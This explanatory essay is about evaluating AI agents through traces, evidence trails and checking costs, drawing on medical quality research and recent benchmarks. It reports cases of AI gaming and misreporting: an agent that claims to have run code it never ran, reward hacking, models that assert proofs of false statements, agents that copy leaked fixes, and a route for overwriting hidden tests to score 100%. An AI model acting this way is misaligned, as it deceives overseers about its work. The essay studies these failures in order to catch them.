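# Evaluating AI agent work by process and evidence rather than final answers

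## Final answers, process and evidence: what can be checked

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, code or databases. A user may ask for a market summary, a software fix or a legal memo, and the agent works alone before returning a result. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) lists medicine, finance, law and infrastructure among the fields where people are trying out agents. An evaluator can judge the result, the process that produced it, or the evidence the agent left for others to check, and the verdict can depend on which of these the evaluator examines.

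The *final answer* is what the agent hands over at the end, such as a number, a document, a code change or an altered database. The *trace* is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls, tool outputs and the changes the agent made. Traces can be long. One of Gritta and colleagues' runs, on a trivia question about motor racing, reached 750,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). An *evidence trail* is material that ties each claim in the work to something a third party can inspect or rerun, such as a page in a company filing or a saved script.

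*Answer-only evaluation* scores the final answer or end state and ignores the steps that led to it. On a benchmark, this usually means comparing the result with a *reference answer*, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. *Process evaluation* checks whether the steps in the trace were sound and permitted. Any check can pass unsound work, which is a *false accept*, or fail sound work, which is a *false reject*.

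### Three agents report 12%

Suppose an investor asks three agents how fast a company's revenue grew last year. Revenue rose from $500 million to $560 million, so the right answer is (560 − 500) / 500, or 12%. All three agents report 12%.

The filings agent downloads the company's annual reports, reads the two revenue figures and divides them in code. The blog agent searches the web, finds a post that gives the growth as 12%, and copies it. The guessing agent calls no tools and writes down a plausible figure for a company of that kind.

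| | Filings agent | Blog agent | Guessing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only evaluation | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Process evaluation | Sound: primary source, calculation run | Weak: no filing opened, no calculation | Unsound: no source consulted |
| Check of the evidence trail | A reader can open the reports and redo the division | A reader can open the post, which only repeats the claim | Nothing to open |

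The top row may not be a mistake if the investor wants one number for one conversation and already knows it is right. But if the investor plans to run the same agent on 400 companies next month, passing the guessing agent is a serious false accept. More questions would expose it without anyone reading a trace, because an agent that picks a whole number between 0 and 20 at random will be right about once in 21 tries. The blog agent is harder to catch this way because it can keep scoring well until it meets a company whose figures the bloggers got wrong.

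El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that a single correct output from an agent "proves nothing", because the agent's work is a trajectory of decisions, tool calls and changes of state. Their point holds for the investor's question, but it is too strong as a general claim. A correct twelve-digit figure is harder to reach by luck than a correct round percentage, so an evaluator can reasonably give it more weight.

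Process evaluation has its own errors. If the filings agent had taken the same revenue figures from the regulator's database instead of the annual reports, a checklist that required the reports would have failed it, which would be a false reject.

Gritta and colleagues made this comparison with three real agents, each built on a different OpenAI model, all of which are now well behind the frontier. They asked the agents for the total points scored by drivers over 28 in a particular Formula 1 race, which the agents had to identify from something a driver had said over the radio at the previous race. The researchers wrote twelve yes-or-no questions about the steps they expected the agents to take, weighted the questions by importance, and turned the answers into a compliance score out of 100.

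- The GPT-4.1 agent gave the right total, 46, and scored 84. It lost marks only because it added up the points itself instead of using the code tool.
- The GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 97 and got the answer wrong. It followed the procedure closely and then made a reasoning error about which drivers counted.
- The o3-mini agent scored 25 and also got the answer wrong. It never looked up the race calendar, named the wrong race, and pretended to run code that it had not run.

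Answer-only evaluation cannot distinguish the last two runs, although one needed a single correction and the other was worthless. The GPT-4.1 agent's 16-point deduction is more debatable. The agent added correctly but lost the points for skipping the calculator, a step that Gritta and colleagues had made mandatory. They explicitly set aside whether it should have used one. An evaluator who cares only about sound work might call the deduction a partial false reject.

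The same study includes 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, on which accuracy and compliance rank two agents in opposite orders. The o3-mini agent answered six questions correctly with an average compliance score of 44, while the GPT-4.1-mini agent answered five correctly with a score of 70. A difference of one question is small, but someone choosing between the two for work in a bank would still want both measures.

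### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine debated the same question sixty years ago. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) sorts the ways of judging care into outcome, process and structure. *Outcome* is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. *Process* is what the doctor did, from taking the history and ordering tests to justifying the diagnosis and carrying out the treatment. *Structure* is the setting, meaning the equipment, the staff's qualifications and how the institution is run.

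Few people dispute that outcomes such as survival matter, and deaths are easy to count. But Donabedian gave several reasons to use outcomes with caution. Patients recover or die for many reasons besides the care they get, some results take decades to appear, and a bad result alone does not show where the fault lay. He still concluded that outcomes were, by and large, the "ultimate validators" of care. Judging the process addresses more directly whether the doctor practised medicine properly, but somebody first has to specify what proper practice is, and Donabedian thought the resulting estimates "less stable and less final". Structure, such as facilities, is fairly easy to document, but researchers had often not established how far good facilities lead to good care.

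The scheme applies fairly well to agents. Structure is the model, its tools and its permissions, and it has the same weakness as before, since the guessing agent may have had the same access to company filings as the filings agent. The trace shows the process. The final answer is only a loose stand-in for the outcome, because what matters to the investor is what happens after they act on the number.

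Donabedian also doubted that means and ends separate cleanly. He described a chain in which each intermediate end serves as a means to the next. Finding the right annual report is a step towards the growth figure and also a small result that an evaluator can check by itself. The Formula 1 checklist likewise has one item for whether the agent searched for the race and another for whether it named the correct one.

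### Process is not the same as evidence

Process is what the agent did, and evidence is what somebody else can look at afterwards. If the filings agent does everything right but hands over only "12%" and leaves no trace of its work, nobody can tell that the work was sound.

In the opposite case, the guessing agent writes 12%, links to the annual reports, and claims that it calculated the figure from them. A reader who opens the reports and does the division will get 12%. The figure is correct and well supported, but the agent's account of its work is false. Evaluators call this a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reached the right end state but broke a rule or gave a false report. An evaluator can check the figure using the evidence trail, but needs the trace to find out whether the agent did the work.

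Donabedian's reviewers faced both problems, because most of them worked from patient records. He asked whether they were rating the record or the care. Clute's study of general practice had concluded that a doctor with inadequate records might still practise good or even excellent medicine. Lembcke found the reverse in one hospital, where nothing in the paperwork showed that many diagnoses were wrong. The hospital's pathologist had reported hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, in 60 to 65 percent of uterine curettages, operations that scrape the lining. Lembcke put the true figure at 5 to 8 percent. To verify such reports, he had competent judges re-examine the original slides and films.

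Another investigator, Rosenfeld, split the reasons for marking a case down into those that poor record-keeping could explain and those that it could not. Hospitals that did badly on one kind tended to do badly on the other, so a gap in the record was a reason to suspect poor care, though well short of proof. Some reviewers also asked the doctors about their cases. In a Michigan study of hospital stays, the extra information changed the verdict in 12.6 percent of cases. But Morehead, who had long experience of such interviews, complained that they left the reviewer either accepting at face value that the care was optimal or concluding that the doctor's statements were untrue. Anyone who asks an agent to explain its own run faces much the same choice.

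Agent work is easier to check than a doctor's in one respect, because a doctor writes the chart, whereas the software around an agent can log each tool call and its result automatically. An evaluator can use this to catch an agent that pretends to run code, since the log will contain no call for the calculation the agent describes.

Evaluators should rely on an agent's tool calls and the data they return before its written reasoning, which deserves less trust. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. To test whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it off at successive points and made the model answer early. If the answer hardly changes, the missing text had little effect on it. In their main model, training made the reasoning matter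 less to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, the reasoning also became less self-contained, so that a second model reading it without the question was less likely to reach the answer it would have given with the question. Larger models may behave differently, and the researchers could repair both measures, without losing accuracy, by rewarding them directly.

El Filali and Bedar demand evidence from evaluators as well. Organisations use evaluation results to approve or withdraw systems, so an auditor should be able to inspect the tests, pass marks and grading rules.

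### Outcome bias

An evaluator who has the full trace of a run can still judge the run by its outcome. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the description ended with a successful operation and −0.05 when it ended with the man's death, although the odds and the reasoning were identical in both versions.

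Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a larger gap than in the original study. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people took that view, and they too rated the decision higher after a success. Most of the others thought that an evaluator should take the outcome into account.

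Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Their students already had every relevant probability, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the decision. An evaluator who has only an agent's final answer is right to use it, because there is little other evidence. An evaluator who has read the traces and still gives the guessing agent and the filings agent the same mark is repeating the students' error of judging by the outcome.

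The comparison with surgery is limited, because eight patients in a hundred die even when the decision to operate was reasonable, while dividing the correct figures correctly always gives 12%. A wrong answer to the investor's question is therefore much stronger evidence of bad work than a patient's death is, but a right answer is weaker evidence of good work, because an agent can copy or guess it.

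### Rewarding steps or results in training

AI developers also choose between rewarding each sound step when they train models (process supervision) and rewarding only the right result (outcome supervision). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school arithmetic and found similar rates of wrong final answers, 22.3% for a model that learned from worked solutions and 23.5% for one that learned from results. Among the correct answers, however, 11.4% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, against 19.8% of the second's, though the human raters often disagreed. One solution gave the right number of face masks but included the step "there are 2 days in a day". Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps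 to train a scoring model. It picked out correct solutions to 78.2% of a set of harder problems and beat a scoring model that had learned from results. Such labels are expensive, and much of the field chose to reward results instead. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded answers that simple rules could check. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they gave up on step rewards because steps are hard to define and judge, and because using a model to score them invites reward hacking, in which the trained model earns high scores without doing better work. Rewarding results took models to the top of answer-only mathematics contests within a year, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs, and trained theirs against a verifier that grades the whole proof. Some developers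 now mix the two kinds of reward for agents. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a scheme that rewards complete success and uses a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, to rank failed runs by how close they came. Evaluation has changed less, and researchers still judge these agents largely by whether the whole run succeeded, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

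## Working out what checking will cost

Reading traces and opening sources takes an evaluator far more work than comparing answers with a key. For much professional work, a proper check also costs many times as much as the agent's run, so it makes sense to estimate the cost before choosing a method.

### When checking is easier than doing

People tend to assume that checking work is easier than doing it, and for a sudoku they are right. A hard one can take an hour to solve, but a filled grid takes only a couple of minutes to check. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged, and then the job is finished. The rules cover everything that matters and the grid contains all the evidence, so the checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku or know how the solver worked.

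The investor's 12% is much like this, since anyone with the annual reports can redo the division. But suppose the investor asks an agent for a ten-page memo on whether to buy the company. Nobody can list in advance everything a good memo must contain, so the checker has to work out what counts as good while reading. The memo should probably cover debt, competitors and lawsuits, but how deeply it should cover each depends on the company, and two competent analysts would weigh them differently.

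The memo also lacks a short *certificate*, meaning a compact piece of evidence that settles whether a claim is true. Some claims have one while close relatives do not. A 190-kilometre route through 40 towns proves that a route under 200 kilometres exists, because anyone can add up the distances. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for every map, that no better route exists. In software, an input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, but a passed test does not prove that a repair is complete. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two AI models, both since superseded, to repair six serious flaws. The models often wrote code that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. (The three researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software.)

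Omissions are even harder to catch. A reader may notice a wrong figure, but a memo that leaves out a lawsuit reads just like a memo about a company that has none. To find the omission, the checker has to search the court records and so redo part of the agent's job. Feigh (2026), in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, compares this with airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat is absent.

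An analyst who writes a memo learns which filings disagree and which estimates look doubtful. Someone checking an agent's memo has to work this out from scratch. Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, cites a review of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. The checker also needs roughly the expertise required to write the memo, and people with that expertise are scarce and expensive. AI makes the shortage worse when it helps people produce work they cannot evaluate themselves.

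Finally, a checker who has found nothing wrong after three hours cannot tell whether the memo is sound or a fourth hour would turn up an error, whereas writers usually know when a draft is good enough. Finding an error adds more work, because somebody has to correct it and check the correction. According to research Feigh cites, people are less likely to fix a mistake when the fix takes more work.

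Most professional work mixes claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. The memo's revenue figures are nearly as easy to check as a sudoku, but its judgement about competitors is harder, so the average effort per check depends heavily on which claims the checker has to cover.

### What an accepted item costs

An evaluator can put these costs together in one formula:

cost per accepted item = (cost to produce + cost to check) / share accepted

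The cost per accepted item is the cost of producing and checking one item divided by the pass rate, because rejected items cost money too. Suppose an agent writes a memo for $4, an expert charges $300 to check it, and 60% of the memos pass. A hundred memos then cost $400 to write and $30,000 to check, or about $507 for each of the 60 that pass.

| | Produce | Check | Accepted | Cost per accepted memo |
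|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4 | $300 | 60% | $507 |
| Free production | $0 | $300 | 60% | $500 |
| Checking at half the price | $4 | $150 | 60% | $257 |
| More reliable agent | $4 | $300 | 90% | $338 |

Making production free saves only $7 per accepted memo, while halving the cost of checking saves $250. A more reliable agent also helps a good deal and can be worth a much higher price. An agent that costs $40 a memo, ten times as much, but gets 75% of its memos through brings the total cost down to $453 per accepted memo.

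The formula assumes that the expert fully checks every memo and discards the failures. If the expert can recognise a hopeless memo early and spends only $50 checking each reject, the cost per accepted memo drops from $507 to $340. If the expert repairs the failures, the total should include the cost of the repairs and the second checks.

A careless checker also makes the figure look better by accepting a larger share of memos. The evaluator therefore has to add the expected loss from false accepts. If 5% of accepted memos are unsound and each costs the investor $2,000, the expected loss is $100 per accepted memo, which brings the total to $607.

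The last step is to compare this total with the cost of having a person do the work, including the cost of that person's mistakes. Suppose an analyst charges $700, including a colleague's review, and 3% of the analyst's memos are unsound. The expected loss from mistakes is then $60, which brings the total to $760, so the agent is cheaper by about $150. The agent's advantage shrinks as mistakes become more expensive, and disappears once a bad memo costs about $9,700. A bad memo could easily cost more than that for someone buying a whole company.

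### Why skipping the check can pay

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy with a similar imbalance. The *cost to automate* a task is the cost of having an agent do it, and the *cost to verify* is the cost of having people confirm that the agent did it properly. In the model, the cost to automate falls rapidly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify doesn't fall as fast because checking is limited by human time, experience and slow feedback. The range of tasks that agents can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. The paper calls this difference the *Measurability Gap* and sorts work into four zones.

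| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In their account, the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, caught on because a person could check the output in seconds. As tasks get longer and riskier, work moves towards the Runaway Risk Zone, where competition tempts firms to use the output without checking it.

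The memo example shows why that can be profitable. Assume that the expert never rejects a sound memo. Then 43 of every 100 memos are unsound, because the expert rejects 40 and misses three. A firm that uses every memo unchecked spends $4 on each and causes an average loss of $860. If the firm bears the whole loss, its cost is $864 a memo, against $607 with checking. If its clients bear three quarters of the loss, the firm's cost is $219 a memo without checking and $532 with it. With these numbers, skipping the check is cheaper for any firm that bears less than about two thirds of the loss.

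Catalini and colleagues call the part of the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality and want liability rules that make firms pay for it. *AI Debt* (2026) applies the same reasoning to offices and courts. When people save time by passing on unchecked AI work, judges, teachers, managers or clients have to check, correct or reject it.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating entry-level jobs removes the training that future experts would get. The researchers call AI checkers a "tempting shortcut" because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

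The argument depends on human time continuing to limit verification. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology". The paper itself is less absolute, since it recommends better monitoring tools and records that would let people verify more. Mathematics and software security have both had to handle large volumes of AI output this year, with different results.

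### 372 families of mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

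The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so that price leaves out most of the attempts. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each family it published, which is still little for original research. An earlier batch was cheaper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports spending roughly $2,000 on tokens for all ten results, although people then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

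Checking such work by hand is slow. In First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, ten solutions cost $36 to produce, while the judging involved a two-day meeting of thirty experts. But about 156 of the 372 results (42%) came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of these results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Its paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is only nine lines. Leech and colleagues think a statement this short leaves little room for rigging, and another programmer has repeated the check.

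A reader who trusts Lean still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Nobody had done this across the collection when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. The check takes expertise, but reading nine lines is much less work than refereeing 199 pages.

The other 216 or so results still needed readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Seventeen problems among 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it includes only the problems people had found in the first few days. Checking also takes more work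 when papers depend on each other. The release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release. Its reader has to check those too.

The Lean proofs are evidence against the assumption that verification stays tied to human time. OpenAI's model wrote the formal proofs for the earlier ten results itself, so the work of making a result checkable moved from the expert to the machine, which does it cheaply. The investor would also save money by having the agent do more of this work. If the agent spent $40 instead of $4 on a memo and used the extra effort to make it half as expensive to check, the cost per accepted memo would fall from $507 to $317. Few fields have anything as strict as Lean, but automated checking is getting cheaper in other fields too.

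### The Glasswing backlog

Software security fits the assumption better. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to help security researchers find and fix software flaws with AI. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs. Its public dashboard gives these totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
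| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The tightest bottleneck comes early, at human review, which Anthropic calls the "rate limiting step". The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and many confirmed flaws were still waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, puts the totals at just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. That is an increase of nearly 9,000 candidates and roughly 400 reviews in 25 days. At that pace the firms would need about five years to clear the existing queue, although the October figures are rounded and some candidates have gone straight to maintainers.

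Finding a flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The queue of findings to check still grows because there are too few qualified reviewers. The cost formula doesn't account for this shortage, since it prices each check as if somebody were available to do it.

The number of fixes is in dispute. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, including the 217 that the ledger lists as fixed. Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the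 flaws they received by Anthropic's count, and about 4% by VulnCheck's. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models. Even the lower figure does not prove that the reports were bad, because writing and releasing a fix takes time.

Anthropic has tried to get around the bottleneck by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, who then do the checking that the outside firms would otherwise have done. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 of these reports. In November it lowered its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

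Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists the other nine as undecided, so at most 15 of the 34, or 44%, can be real vulnerabilities. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed.

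That gap exists partly because the firms and Stenberg are checking against different specifications. The firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it, whereas Stenberg asks whether it makes curl unsafe. One project is also a small sample. But the checking does take work. In May, Stenberg described how hours of it had reduced five supposedly confirmed flaws in curl to a single minor one.

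Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws and reports each finding only after checking it with evidence that others can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws reported. These figures are Cornelißen's own and cover only 15 projects, but they suggest that checking before reporting can save maintainers a lot of work.

The evidence from mathematics and Glasswing suggests that Catalini and colleagues are right about work that still needs an expert's judgement but too pessimistic about work that a machine can certify. For example, a computer can rerun an attack on curl, but a person has to decide whether the attack matters.

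### Time that workers spend checking

There is much less evidence on how long ordinary workers spend checking AI output. Feigh calls the time and mental effort of checking the *verification burden*. One executive assistant who uses AI to draft itineraries and briefings told Feigh that she now sets aside time to check them thoroughly.

The best-known experiment that Feigh cites is a randomised trial from 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed that it had made them faster. METR, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, does not sell coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial stake in the result. The 19% is the overall effect of using AI, including time spent writing prompts and waiting for output, so it does not measure checking alone. AI coding tools have also improved a lot since then. Feigh notes that other researchers have found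 productivity gains in office work, and does not claim that checking slows every job by the same amount.

In a July 2026 survey, the security vendor Echo asked more than 80 senior US security leaders what most held back their efforts to secure the software they depend on. Help Net Security reports that 37% named finding more flaws than they could fix, and that only 11% planned to spend next on more detection. Echo has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey measured opinions about a backlog, not hours of work.

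Workers may also check less carefully as an agent improves. Feigh points out that writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, and people who work with usually reliable automation tend to become less vigilant. If checking time falls, the work may have become easier to check, or people may be checking it less carefully. To find out which, an evaluator can plant a few known mistakes and count how many the checkers find. The evaluator should also time the checking rather than rely on workers' estimates, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up.

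## Deciding whether a final-answer score is enough

Expert checking is expensive, so an evaluator has good reason to score only the final answer when that score is trustworthy. Whether it is trustworthy depends on how often the test passes unsound work and fails sound work.

### How many passes are sound

Suppose an agent writes 200 code changes, half of them sound, and a test passes 95% of the sound changes and 40% of the unsound ones. Then 95 sound changes and 40 unsound ones pass, so about 70% of the passing changes are sound. A leaderboard would score the agent at 67.5% (135 of 200), although only 50% of its changes are sound.

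| Work that is sound | Sound work that passes | Unsound work that passes | Reported score | Passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 96% |
| 20% | 95% | 40% | 51% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | 64% |

The same test is nearly enough on its own for an agent that is right 90% of the time, but almost useless for one that is right 20% of the time. The weaker agent's score of 51% doesn't show this problem. A fail is more informative than a pass, since only five of the 65 failing changes in the first example are sound.

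A test that passes this many unsound changes can still save money as a filter. If an expert charges $300 to check each change and never makes a mistake, checking all 200 costs $600 per sound change. Checking only the 135 that pass costs about $426 per sound change but misses five sound ones. Running the same test again adds nothing, because the same 40 unsound changes will pass.

Evaluators rarely know these percentages in advance. To estimate them, someone has to look closely at samples of both passes and fails. Researchers who have done this have found problems in both.

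### Right answers without proofs

In Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, contestants raise each number in row *n* of Pascal's triangle to the power *k*, add the results and divide by *n* + 1. They have to find every *k* for which this gives a whole number for all *n*. With *n* = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^*k*)/3, which is whole exactly when *k* is even. Anyone who tries that one case can write down the right answer, "all even numbers". The hard part is proving that even values of *k* work for every other *n*, and grading only the final answer gives no credit for that proof.

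In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six problems to eleven models. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced olympiad mathematicians graded each proof out of seven points. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 5. At the time, leading models were matching top human contestants in competitions that grade only a numerical answer. The graders often saw models check a few small cases and assert that the pattern continued, which can help find a number but doesn't prove a theorem. The models also nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

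The gap between proof and final-answer scores has closed for frontier models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USAMO and 97% on two contests graded only on final answers. Claude Fable 5 then solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). A different model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

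Weaker models still scored lower on proofs than on final answers this spring. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78% on final-answer contests and 47% on the USAMO proofs, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro averaged 76% and 61%. Someone choosing between them on final answers alone would have picked Claude, which did worse on the proofs, though the USAMO's six problems are too few for a firm ranking. NVIDIA's olympiad system reached the gold-medal threshold this year with 30 points out of 42. But Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the official graders gave one point each to two proofs that AI verifiers had credited.

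A related weakness, claiming to prove false statements, has lasted longer. *Beyond Benchmarks* altered statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, but many other models did so less than 20% of the time. A finished-looking proof from one of those models was poor evidence that the statement was true.

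### Leaked answers

An agent can also score well because the answers were in its model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that the rest of the program still works. The original fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data.

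OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one bug from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its fix from the task's ID number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description never explicitly requests. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

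Agents can also look up the answer during a run. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, the project's stored history sometimes contained the fix. The coding-tool company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the fix from that history or from the web, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Runs that retrieved the fix had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only about 14, so the model could apparently pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings over the same kind of copying, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes.

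Reading the trace exposes an agent that copies the fix from the project's history, but may miss a model that remembers the fix from training. Using problems with no published solutions is therefore more reliable.

### Credit for doing nothing

An agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, when it should have scored zero. A working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the benchmark's requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should refuse these requests, and the benchmark checks for a refusal by confirming that the database has not changed. An agent that returns an empty message also leaves the database unchanged, so it gets credit for refusing.

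Zhu, Jin and colleagues found this flaw while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). The checklist has one part on reporting and two on validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means that a passing result indicates success. The do-nothing agent violates task validity because it passes without being able to read a ticket rule. A wrong code change that passes incomplete tests violates outcome validity.

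The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Several of the flaws were large:

- On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any job. The tests sat in a password-protected archive, but overwriting its contents did not require the password.
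- KernelBench tests code for graphics chips on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data, which inflated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.
- CVE-Bench, which tests hacking, counted one kind of database attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.
- On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed. The leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low on that section.

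These figures describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and some of the flaws are easy to repair. Finding them also takes less work than expert review. An evaluator can run an agent that does nothing, one that lists every possible answer and one that guesses, and investigate if any of them scores well. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running an automatic solver known to be right, because if it fails, the task or the test is broken.

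### Tests that miss requirements

A software test covers only what its author thought to check. In a study from March 2026, METR examined how much the tests in SWE-bench Verified leave out. Four active maintainers, who decide what enters the real projects, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 of the benchmark's issues. They came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The benchmark's automated grader had passed 265 of the 296 changes.

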